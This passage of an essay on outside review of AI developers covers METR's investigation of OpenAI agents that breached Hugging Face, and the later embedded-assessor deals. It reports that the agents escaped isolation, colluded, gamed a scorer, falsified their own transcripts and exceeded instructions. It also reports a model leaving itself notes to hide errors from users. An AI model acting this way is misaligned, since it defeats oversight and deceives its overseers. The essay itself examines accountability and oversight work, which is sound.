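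The drawback is that the same few groups keep appearing. People from METR and SecureBio worked on both STREAM and AEF-1, and METR has reviewed or tested models from most of the leading American developers. If these groups share an assumption, their agreement gives the public weaker evidence than it seems to. If three reviewers each have a 30% chance of missing a particular flaw, the chance that all three miss it is under 3% when their mistakes are independent, but may be close to 30% when they all rely on the same faulty test.

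In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that independent evaluation relies on the goodwill of a few companies and is open to capture by industry and by a particular ideology. They think it focuses too much on catastrophic risks from frontier models and neglects harm in everyday uses, such as screening job applicants. They want lawmakers, not evaluators, to decide which risks need outside checks. They work for organisations that evaluate AI or advise on it, so they have an interest in a wider market. Their criticism still applies to most of the reviews described so far, which would reveal little about whether a hiring tool treats applicants fairly.

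Adding members to a network does not necessarily add independent opinions. Adan and colleagues studied three joint tests by the international network and found that the institutes that led each test also ran the models. For a 2025 test of agents, Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated material into Kiswahili. Singapore and Britain led the exercise, and there is no record of Kenya running a model. The Kenyan tasks probably covered dangers that the others would have missed, but a mistake in the central setup could have affected every country's results.

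Disclosure standards carry less of this risk than standard tests. Companies that follow STREAM choose their own methods and describe their choice, so outsiders with different assumptions can criticise it. A shared test can spread its faults to everyone who uses it. SecureBio keeps some of its questions private and regularly compares models' scores on these with their scores on the rest. This can show whether a model has learned the answers to the shared questions, but not whether SecureBio chose the wrong questions.

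## The outside investigation of OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident

In its four-company report in May 2026, METR concluded that AI agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment. In July, agents at OpenAI that were communicating without permission broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI then let three outsiders study the agents' records, so reviewers could examine an actual failure as well as the company's account of it.

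### The breach and its discovery

OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack software, and it ran them with fewer safeguards than it applies to its public products. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they got around both restrictions. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents gained extensive control over parts of Hugging Face's systems and obtained a limited amount of private data. Most of them ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release.

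Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. One of OpenAI's teams had noticed signs of unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant those signs were.

### METR's proposal for investigating incidents

On 28 July, METR published a proposal for how outsiders could investigate such incidents and share their findings. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wanted developers to keep systematic records of agent misbehaviour and investigate the worst cases in depth. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them closely. METR's four-company report had already documented 44 incidents in which agents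 acted against their users' intentions.

METR says investigators should find out which models took part in the misbehaviour, under what conditions and with what safeguards, and how the agents' reasoning changed along the way. They should also ask whether the agents deceived people or colluded, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR also wants to know whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fixes would reliably prevent it.

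To answer these questions, investigators would need to run the models themselves and try to reproduce the behaviour. They would also need complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and a way to search the training data for similar incidents. Ideally, researchers could also remove parts of the training data to see how the behaviour changed. METR thought a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggested narrower ones could give the public the basic facts sooner.

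### What OpenAI agreed to

On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to a narrow investigation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) names the investigators as Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked for METR under contract.

| METR's proposal | What the investigators got |
|---|---|
| Run all the models involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
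| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, covering most of the relevant activity |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None; the causes in training were out of scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

OpenAI said its own researchers could not use the main model either, because it had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident.

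The mandate consisted of seven questions about which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they collaborated or hid their actions, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself had contributed. The investigators could not examine whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, or how well OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation and planned fixes worked. The mandate covered only 26 June to 13 July, though agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and compromised more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

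These limits left the public with only OpenAI's word on some important points. For example, OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also says that training had reinforced a tendency towards complex cheating. Both statements may well be true, and the second reflects poorly on OpenAI, but METR had no mandate to check them. OpenAI said in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that the outside assessment had informed its own analysis. METR did not see OpenAI's account before publication.

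METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. It could describe the scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed METR to publish 30 of them, so METR paraphrased some of the others. METR said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise.

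METR also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. It worried that a bad experience might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and admitted that this had influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stood by its conclusions.

Critics blamed OpenAI for the investigation's terms. A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents. The AI Now Institute's *After OpenAI's Bots Went Rogue, Watchdogs Were Kept on a Short Leash* quotes Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee, arguing that outsiders get access to nuclear and aircraft systems despite intellectual property concerns. METR called the exercise an excellent precedent,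 partly because OpenAI had brought outsiders in while its own investigation was still running.

### Why two days were not enough

The original plan was a single two-day visit. The investigators started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and received about 200 more on request. They got the full record of the main message board only late on the final day. In their first draft, they said they could not draw confident conclusions.

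OpenAI invited the outside investigators back for 5 and 6 August. To check how complete the transcripts were, the investigators picked messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. They found the agents behind only 3 of the 15 messages about Hugging Face. OpenAI found the agents behind 6 with a more detailed search, and a larger sample suggested that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

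OpenAI then used a simple keyword search to assemble a much larger set of transcripts, and the investigators returned on 15 and 16 August. They could now link 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent in the set. METR estimated that its transcripts captured a little over 90% of the activity on the message board.

The extra visits also changed the findings, because the investigators did not learn until the third visit that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. If they had published after the planned two days, they might have trusted altered records. METR and OpenAI published separate reports on 26 August.

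### What the investigators found

Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. In the test, each agent had to break into a piece of software through a specified weakness. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible, and agents stuck on these began looking for ways to trick the automated scorer into passing them.

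METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, whereas earlier reports had described an attempt to steal the answers. Many agents could already produce the answer to their task, but expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents could apparently have cheated without attacking anyone.

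The agents also cooperated, though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. Some risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the others. Many recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their instructions, but this seldom stopped them. METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that tried to.

At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained false records of commands or their results. All the examples METR found were small, obvious tests that the agents hoped to develop into a way of fooling the scorer. METR could not rule out having missed subtler falsification. METR's president testified to the US Senate about the incident on 30 September. In October, METR argued in a post that developers should protect the tools they use to observe AI systems as critical security infrastructure.

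METR also did not know why a large share of the agents stopped running at about the same time on 12 July. An OpenAI researcher suggested that the agents might have cooperated because OpenAI had trained them to work together in other settings, but investigating this was outside METR's mandate.

### Using AI agents to read the evidence

Many of the transcripts ran to several million tokens, the word fragments that models process. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which takes about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Even at one million tokens each, reading all 1,300 transcripts would have taken one person more than 30 years of full-time work.

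The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents searched the transcripts, classified what they found and picked out passages for people to read. They also wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was often hard to follow and often didn't highlight the most important findings. METR said the agents had significantly worse judgement than human researchers, and that a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of their errors.

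Some of the errors were basic. One agent overlooked a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whatever they were reading. When an attacking agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with an innocent description, the agent summarising the episode did not make clear that the description was deceptive.

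METR's use of GPT-5.6 Sol in the investigation also created a conflict of interest of sorts, because the same model had powered about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. METR saw no sign that the model had lied, but was not confident that it would have noticed if the model had. Using another developer's model would have reduced this worry, though OpenAI might have been reluctant to let a competitor's system process its confidential transcripts.

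The investigators checked the work as far as they could by reading many messages themselves, along with selected and random parts of transcripts, and they rewrote their instructions when the results were poor. They tested their method for estimating when events happened on about 139,000 known times, estimating each from the times around it, and the median error was 12 seconds. They then compared 20 of their timestamps with OpenAI's records. They also searched the full set of transcripts for 12 particular kinds of behaviour, but did not have time to read much of the analysis from several of these searches.

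These checks support some findings better than others. The figure of 1,200 agents comes mostly from a keyword search, so it depends little on an AI's judgement, while the figure of 700 attackers depends on GPT-5.6 Sol's classifications. The evidence on motive is weaker still. An AI agent examined 100 attackers and judged that about 60 were mainly trying to understand the scorer and about 30 were mainly trying to get solutions or other agents' records. METR did not have time to inspect those judgements carefully, and thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

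Findings that a behaviour was rare need the most caution. METR reported that agents seldom tried to hide from people, but it could not count attempts that its searches missed. Suppose that 3 of the 1,300 transcripts contained a serious attempt to deceive OpenAI's staff. Someone who carefully read 30 random transcripts would miss all three about 93% of the time, so spot checks cannot make up for an unreliable search. METR's early search for deception missed the falsified records, and the later search designed to find them still missed some known cases.

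METR was probably right to use AI anyway, since it could not have done a similar investigation in six days without it. Reviewers will face the same problem whenever they examine large groups of agents, and as the groups grow, people will be able to read a smaller share of the evidence.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). On 1 October, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR.

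The dismissals followed a leak inquiry. On 1 September, a news site had reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. The Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a syndicated Wall Street Journal report, says OpenAI suspected the three of passing details of its model designs to an outside safety researcher. Balesni said the company's investigators named the researcher as Greenblatt, who had just helped METR investigate OpenAI. Security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their Signal chats with the outside researcher to disappear.

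According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had violated clear policies on sensitive information, and called the matter a breach of trust. It denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns or speaking out. It said it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings. It has not publicly specified what information it says they mishandled.

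The fired researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but was given no details and nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believed the real reason was months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

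Balesni recalled being told in an exit call that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He said he had OpenAI's permission to discuss a monitoring proposal with Greenblatt and had first removed company secrets from it. Wang was told the problem was repeated access to an executive's email. Wang had asked OpenAI to remove that access nearly a year earlier, and reported opening a sensitive message by mistake. OpenAI's spokeswoman then said the company had no problem with the access itself, which makes Wang's dismissal especially hard to understand.

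Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to the news site, and METR has since hired him. The public evidence does not show which side is right. A company has good reason to dismiss employees who leak its model designs, and thezvi accepted in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that OpenAI might have legal and ethical reasons not to explain itself. But without an explanation, other employees cannot tell what they need to avoid.

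### Why reviewers need employees who will talk

The investigators of the Hugging Face incident could not search OpenAI's systems and had to request data, so they needed employees to tell them what data existed and how OpenAI had selected what it provided. Several researchers also told them that the models had been creating improvised message boards since at least May, which the transcripts from July could not have shown. METR had similarly sought private interviews at Anthropic in 2025 to check the company's official answers against what its staff knew.

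Employees can make a review much less useful without lying. A nervous employee might answer only the exact question, refer everything else to a lawyer, or keep quiet about a doubt that would have led the reviewer to ask for another dataset. The reviewer would probably never find out. Wang worried that employees would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. Korbak said former colleagues were already afraid to talk to outsiders. Both are in dispute with OpenAI, so their accounts are not neutral. Still, if someone whose job was to talk to METR believes he lost that job for doing so, his former colleagues have an obvious reason to be careful.

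In a letter to OpenAI's leadership, the three asked the company to keep its promise to bring in outside reviewers and to set out clearly how employees may work with them. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. thezvi thought clear, sensible rules would be an important early test of this. The rules would need to specify which subjects are off limits and which channels employees may use, so that employees could check what is allowed before a conversation instead of finding out from a security investigation.

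Korbak had also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI had not done so by late October, when METR published a test of OpenAI's internal monitoring. In November, OpenAI made further agreements on outside review.

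## Reviewers working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The outsiders who studied the Hugging Face incident spent six days at OpenAI and relied on the company to find the records they needed. In September 2026, soon after they published, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside reviewers much more access. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that future AI systems could create serious risks for society and that independent auditors should have permanent access to their developers. According to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026), Amodei named METR as a suitable organisation. On 12 September, as thezvi recounts, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, using the phrase "employee-like access".

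An employee can open a document without requesting it, read what colleagues write to each other, and ask someone in another team why a system was off last week. Reviewers need this kind of access, but they also need the right to publish what they find, which employees don't normally have. That right was the hardest part to negotiate.

### The dispute over publication

Reviewers initially had limited control over what they could publish. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff to publish its summary (METR, 2026).

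That summer, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher into OpenAI to test the systems that monitor its agents, also under tight terms. The researchers worked there from 21 July to 11 August, starting on the day OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they saw internal code and documentation and could talk to some technical staff, but they had escorts on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what it had redacted.

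In mid-October Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with earlier reviews told Reuters that information the companies consider crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. No contract will remove that conflict entirely, so somebody has to decide which interest prevails when a fact involves both.

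The companies also worried that reviewers might take secrets to rivals. This is a fair concern, especially as METR now has agreements with both. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that evaluators who work for several developers may pass on know-how unintentionally. They list precautions from other industries, such as escorts, on-site reading rooms, accounts that expire, and logs of who opened which file. These all protect secrets without giving the company any say over a reviewer's conclusions.

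Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported on 22 September that OpenAI had set out four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for them to follow. One principle was that OpenAI should have time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That is reasonable if the delay is short, since publicly describing an unfixed flaw in a monitoring system could help someone exploit it.

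### Anthropic's agreement with METR

A source quoted by Reuters said Anthropic became more open in the negotiations. Anthropic announced the result on 15 October. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

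METR can publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without prior approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories, and CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* lists customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture. METR can publicly say that it thinks a redaction is unjustified, as long as it does not reveal what was removed.

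Reuters describes the same three kinds of information as off limits to METR altogether. A reviewer of catastrophic risk can usually manage without customer data or lawyers' letters, but the exclusion of model architecture could matter more. In 2025 METR asked Anthropic to confirm that Claude Opus 4 did not do large amounts of hidden computation between words. The answer depends partly on how the model is built, so a reviewer who can't see the architecture has to rely more on what the company says.

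Anthropic is developing three tiers of evaluators, and METR is the only organisation in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge publicly. Those in the highest tier have similar publication rights and also get employee-like access.

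SecureBio, which is in the lowest tier, is reviewing the August risk report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and better publication rights after the review. This creates an awkward incentive, because Anthropic will decide whether to promote SecureBio after reading its review. The need for approval also fits poorly with AEF-1, the standard SecureBio helped to write, which requires evaluators to control how they present their results.

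Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, on a partnership that would include model evaluations and adversarial testing. Anthropic has held talks with Hugging Face as well.

### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. Depending on the assessment, they may receive source code, training data, records from monitoring systems and checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying this access will help them "uncover failures we may not have anticipated".

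Apollo will send six people to OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo plans two public reports, one on what training encourages and the other on tests, internal use and detection.

METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for doing well at tasks. METR can question checkpoints from the run, read records of the model's attempts, and see what OpenAI's monitors flagged. It sets its own priorities within the run. The Hugging Face investigators could not examine how training had produced the agents' behaviour. METR's access allows some study of that link between training and behaviour. OpenAI and METR have also agreed in principle to another test of OpenAI's monitoring, broader than the summer's,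 but have not settled its scope.

Transluce will spend six weeks on site at OpenAI, judging the quality and coverage of the tests the company uses to detect bad behaviour after the main training. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives deception, manipulation and reward hacking (gaming the scoring of a task) as examples. Both sides hope to follow the pilot with about eight weeks of work in early 2027, when Transluce would also learn how test results affect decisions to release models. The follow-up may be more important than the pilot, since good tests achieve little if executives ignore the results.

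According to thezvi, Transluce will not be able to tell the public what it finds about models that OpenAI uses only internally. These include some of the models the public has most reason to ask about, since most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an internal model that OpenAI never planned to release.

Goodfire will use its software to monitor training runs and find the causes of unwanted behaviour. The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some of them. thezvi thought this looked a lot like contract work, and cited a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined. The work may well make the models safer, but it is more like technical help for OpenAI than a check on the company's claims.

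### The claims Apollo will test

OpenAI and Apollo have agreed on four claims:

- Training did not give the models an incentive for subversion.
- Strong evaluations and deliberate attempts to provoke subversion do not produce it.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind subversion.

If models can plan subversion without leaving traces in their reasoning, OpenAI may have missed attempts in both the tests and the internal records, so finding none there is much less reassuring.

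The definition of subversion also matters. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI has already reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, began leaving instructions for future versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. In July, OpenAI's agents got around restrictions and falsified some of their records. A strict reader might say these facts already contradict two of the claims. OpenAI could reply that the agents were gaming a test and had no lasting aim of undermining its control. The agreement limits Apollo to particular models and periods, so a favourable verdict might not cover either episode, and readers will need to check its dates and models as carefully as its conclusion.

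### What employees can tell reviewers

Apollo can interview only employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance, though it can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list.

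Apollo can also publish information from these conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can publish the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

The rule is sensible. Employees can misremember, or describe a plan that the company later dropped, so a reviewer should look for confirmation before publishing. But OpenAI controls one of the two ways to get confirmation and much of the evidence needed for the other. The Hugging Face investigators, for example, learned about the message boards of May from staff, not from their transcripts. Under Apollo's terms, they would have needed an attestation or access to older records. OpenAI might well have given the attestation, but it would have more reason to hesitate over an unwelcome fact that nobody outside the company knew, particularly now that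 California has sued it over incidents that the state describes as a loss of control.

The approved list may have a larger effect than the attestation rule. The employee who knows about a problem may be someone neither OpenAI nor Apollo thought to list. That person would have to approach Apollo knowing that OpenAI would hear of it, and OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers a few weeks earlier in a dispute over their contact with outsiders.

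### The two arrangements compared

Apollo's agreement is the closest match at OpenAI to METR's at Anthropic, since each brings in six people and aims at public reports.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six | Six |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessors, without customer data, privileged legal material or model architecture | Material relevant to four agreed claims, for particular models and periods |
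| Grounds for withholding access | The three excluded categories | Technical infeasibility, security risks and intellectual property |
| Interviews | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Approved staff; OpenAI must be involved before others speak in substance |
| Redaction | Narrow categories; METR can dispute redactions publicly | Confidential information, including evidence for conclusions, but not merely because it is unfavourable; Apollo can explain the effect |
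| Veto | None over findings on risks, incidents and practices | None over conclusions, but information from staff needs attestation or independent support |
| Duration | Press reports give no end date | Four months |

Both redaction rules protect secrets, and neither lets the company remove a finding just because it is embarrassing. But "confidential information" can cover nearly everything a reviewer learns inside a company, while Anthropic's categories are fairly specific. Apollo might therefore have to publish a serious conclusion while disclosing little of the evidence for it, as METR did in its study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

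The scope differs even more. METR can assess Anthropic's practices and incidents as well as its models, while Apollo has a list of claims to test. A problem with OpenAI's computer security, for example, would fall outside Apollo's remit unless it affected one of those claims. One advantage of a narrow remit is that Apollo's six people may be able to give a well-supported answer on subversion in four months, which they could hardly do for the whole company.

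### METR's conditions

On 14 October, the day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed terms for outside assessments. Reuters summarised the terms as private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

As written, Anthropic's agreement does well against these conditions. METR can publish without waiting for approval and discuss redactions openly, and the three excluded categories are public. Anthropic's encouragement to staff should make interviews easier, but the value of those interviews will depend on whether employees can talk to METR without their managers finding out what they said.

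Apollo's agreement is weaker on private interviews, because OpenAI chooses whom Apollo can speak to, but it is more open. Apollo has published many of the terms, including several unflattering ones, and its reports will list the questions it could not assess. OpenAI's protocols include a responsible disclosure period before publication, so how soon a report appears will depend partly on how long OpenAI needs to fix the problems Apollo finds.

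In October, METR also described how to assess whether a developer's agents might behave dangerously. It wanted a broad survey of misalignment by researchers, ideally with "codebase and infrastructure access comparable to what an employee" doing similar work would have. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's new assignment is narrower. One training run, even the largest, can't show how common a problem is across the company's models.

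### A scale for access

Charnock and colleagues offer a more technical way to assess an evaluator's access, dividing it into access to the model, information about it, and time.

An evaluator with black-box access sends the model questions and reads its answers, and sometimes its written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word, and the ability to train it further. White-box access lets the evaluator see all the model's internal calculations. The information a company shares can be minimal, substantial or comprehensive. For the company's own tests, these levels might mean yes-or-no assurances, a detailed description of the methods, or the full reports and transcripts.

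Charnock and colleagues combine these into three access levels:

| Level | Model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | More than 20 business days |

They thought developers could already offer AL2 without serious security risks. No outside evaluator appeared to have had white-box access to a closed model, and none appeared to have had more than 20 business days.

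Both companies have now given reviewers much more time than that. Four months is more than 80 business days, and Transluce's six weeks are about 30. In 2025, Apollo had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

OpenAI is also giving Apollo a lot of information, including relevant code, datasets, and reinforcement learning results with the rewards and any available reasoning. For the chosen models, this probably comes close to the comprehensive level. Apollo's access to the models themselves looks weaker. It can send queries to checkpoints, which is black-box access on this scale, and there is no public sign that it will be able to study the models' internals.

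This could be a real handicap. Charnock and colleagues warn that one kind of access does not replace another. For example, an evaluator with black-box access may find it very hard to detect a hidden backdoor (a behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off), even with the entire training dataset. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), published six months before Apollo's agreement, similarly argues that black-box tests are no longer enough for threats such as deception. Goodfire will analyse the models' internals at OpenAI, but mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

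METR's access at Anthropic is harder to classify. Access like that of the company's risk assessors should include comprehensive information on tests and safeguards. But Anthropic's exclusion of architecture probably rules out some white-box access, because full white-box access would reveal a good deal about a model's architecture.

The scale was designed for testing whether models have dangerous abilities. It does not cover interviews, internal messages or publication rights, which matter more when reviewers work inside a company. A company could meet AL3 and still stop an evaluator from talking to anyone or publishing anything.

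### Did OpenAI keep its pledge?

Most critics judged OpenAI against Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack. Von Arx said interviews help reviewers find their blind spots. Slack messages can do the same, with the advantage that staff wrote them before they knew a reviewer would read them.

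thezvi welcomed the agreements as worthwhile work by credible organisations that nobody had forced OpenAI to hire, but said they did not meet Altman's commitment. None of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which thezvi considers the main job of an embedded evaluator. OpenAI also presented the agreements as supporting its commitments under a White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge, which thezvi took as a sign that it was backing away. Nathan Calvin, whom thezvi quotes, called METR's assignment extremely narrow but thought the collaborations reasonable as a first step.

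The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October also saw the agreements as a retreat. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access during his last week at the company. He had asked colleagues why they were negotiating when Altman had already promised the access, and said nobody had a good answer.

Mother Jones was harsher, arguing that a truly independent investigation would not let OpenAI have the final say on much of what assessors examine, or give each assessor different terms. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, a possible source of bias, but the facts about access come mainly from OpenAI and its assessors.

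OpenAI replied that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations. It expects to deepen the relationships and share what it learns. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's assurance work, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

The reply is partly right. AEF-1 covers outside evaluations in general and requires enough technical access for the question under study, which does not settle whether a reviewer working inside a company should be able to read its Slack messages. But OpenAI had some guidance to draw on. METR had published its proposals a month earlier, and Anthropic, a competitor, had accepted broader terms. Conrad Stosz, who chairs the forum behind AEF-1, is also head of governance at Transluce, one of OpenAI's four assessors, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

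The main complaint also has little to do with the lack of a standard. OpenAI itself promised "employee-like access", and limiting reviewers to approved contacts and agreed claims, without access to Slack, does not fit that description. OpenAI could still honour the pledge in a later phase.

### Resident bank examiners

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators station permanent examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison is useful, though not entirely favourable to Anthropic.

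The obvious weakness is the small number of reviewers. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks get teams of resident examiners who rotate and follow procedures developed over decades. Six people with employee-level access would receive the same large volume of risk reviews, incident reports and test results as an employee. Krell expected them to spend most of their time keeping up, with some material going unread. METR could hand more of the reading to AI agents, though these proved unreliable in the Hugging Face investigation.

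Anthropic could admit more reviewers, but the difference in legal power between them and bank examiners is harder to fix. Bank examiners work for the state. They have a legal right to a bank's records, and their agency can order the bank to change its practices. METR has only the access Anthropic agreed to give it, and it can't compel an answer, fine anyone or delay a model.

METR has one advantage over bank examiners in that it can publish its findings, whereas their reports on individual banks are normally confidential. Because METR has no legal powers, most of its leverage comes from the prospect of bad publicity. Redactions therefore weaken METR more than confidentiality weakens bank examiners, who can still get a problem fixed without telling the public.

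Examiners who spend years in one bank may also start to see things as its managers do, which is one reason to rotate them. METR faces the same risk. Its staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as Infobae notes, and it has acknowledged that its wish to stay on good terms with companies influenced parts of its earlier reports. Anthropic's advice to treat METR's people like colleagues should get them better information, but it will also make them less comfortable publishing something that hurts those colleagues. Rotation would help, but each departure from a team of six would take away a lot of knowledge about how the company works.

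OpenAI's short agreements leave less time for such ties to form, and its protocols provide for conflict disclosures and cool-off periods. But short agreements create a different pressure, because reviewers may want further access. Apollo hopes that its pilot will lead to broader access, and Transluce hopes to return in 2027. Both will be writing about a company that can decide not to invite them back, unlike a bank, which can't turn away its examiners for writing a report it disliked.

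### Publications so far

Neither company's new arrangement has yet produced much that the public can read. By 5 November, METR had not listed any publication under its embedded Anthropic team's name. After the October announcement, it published two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report and the study of research acceleration. Anthropic had more control over these than the new agreement allows, so they don't show how its terms work in practice.

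Too little time has passed at OpenAI. Transluce's six-week pilot would run until Christmas even if it had started on 13 November, the day Transluce announced it. Apollo did not say when its four months would begin.

The best available examples are therefore two smaller exercises from earlier in 2026, each lasting three weeks. METR published one in March, after one of its staff tried to defeat some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's agents. The other was METR and Redwood's test at OpenAI, published on 22 October. Both found new vulnerabilities. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had fixed all those affecting the safeguards it was using, but they had not verified the fixes. A reviewer who stayed longer than three weeks would be well placed to do so.

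## American accords, laws and bills on outside review

Anthropic and OpenAI admit outside reviewers voluntarily, and either could decline to renew its agreements. OpenAI presented its four agreements as support for a White House accord, which is also voluntary. State laws in California and New York require companies to disclose how they use outside reviewers, and a bill in Congress would require the largest developers to undergo outside review.

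### The White House accord

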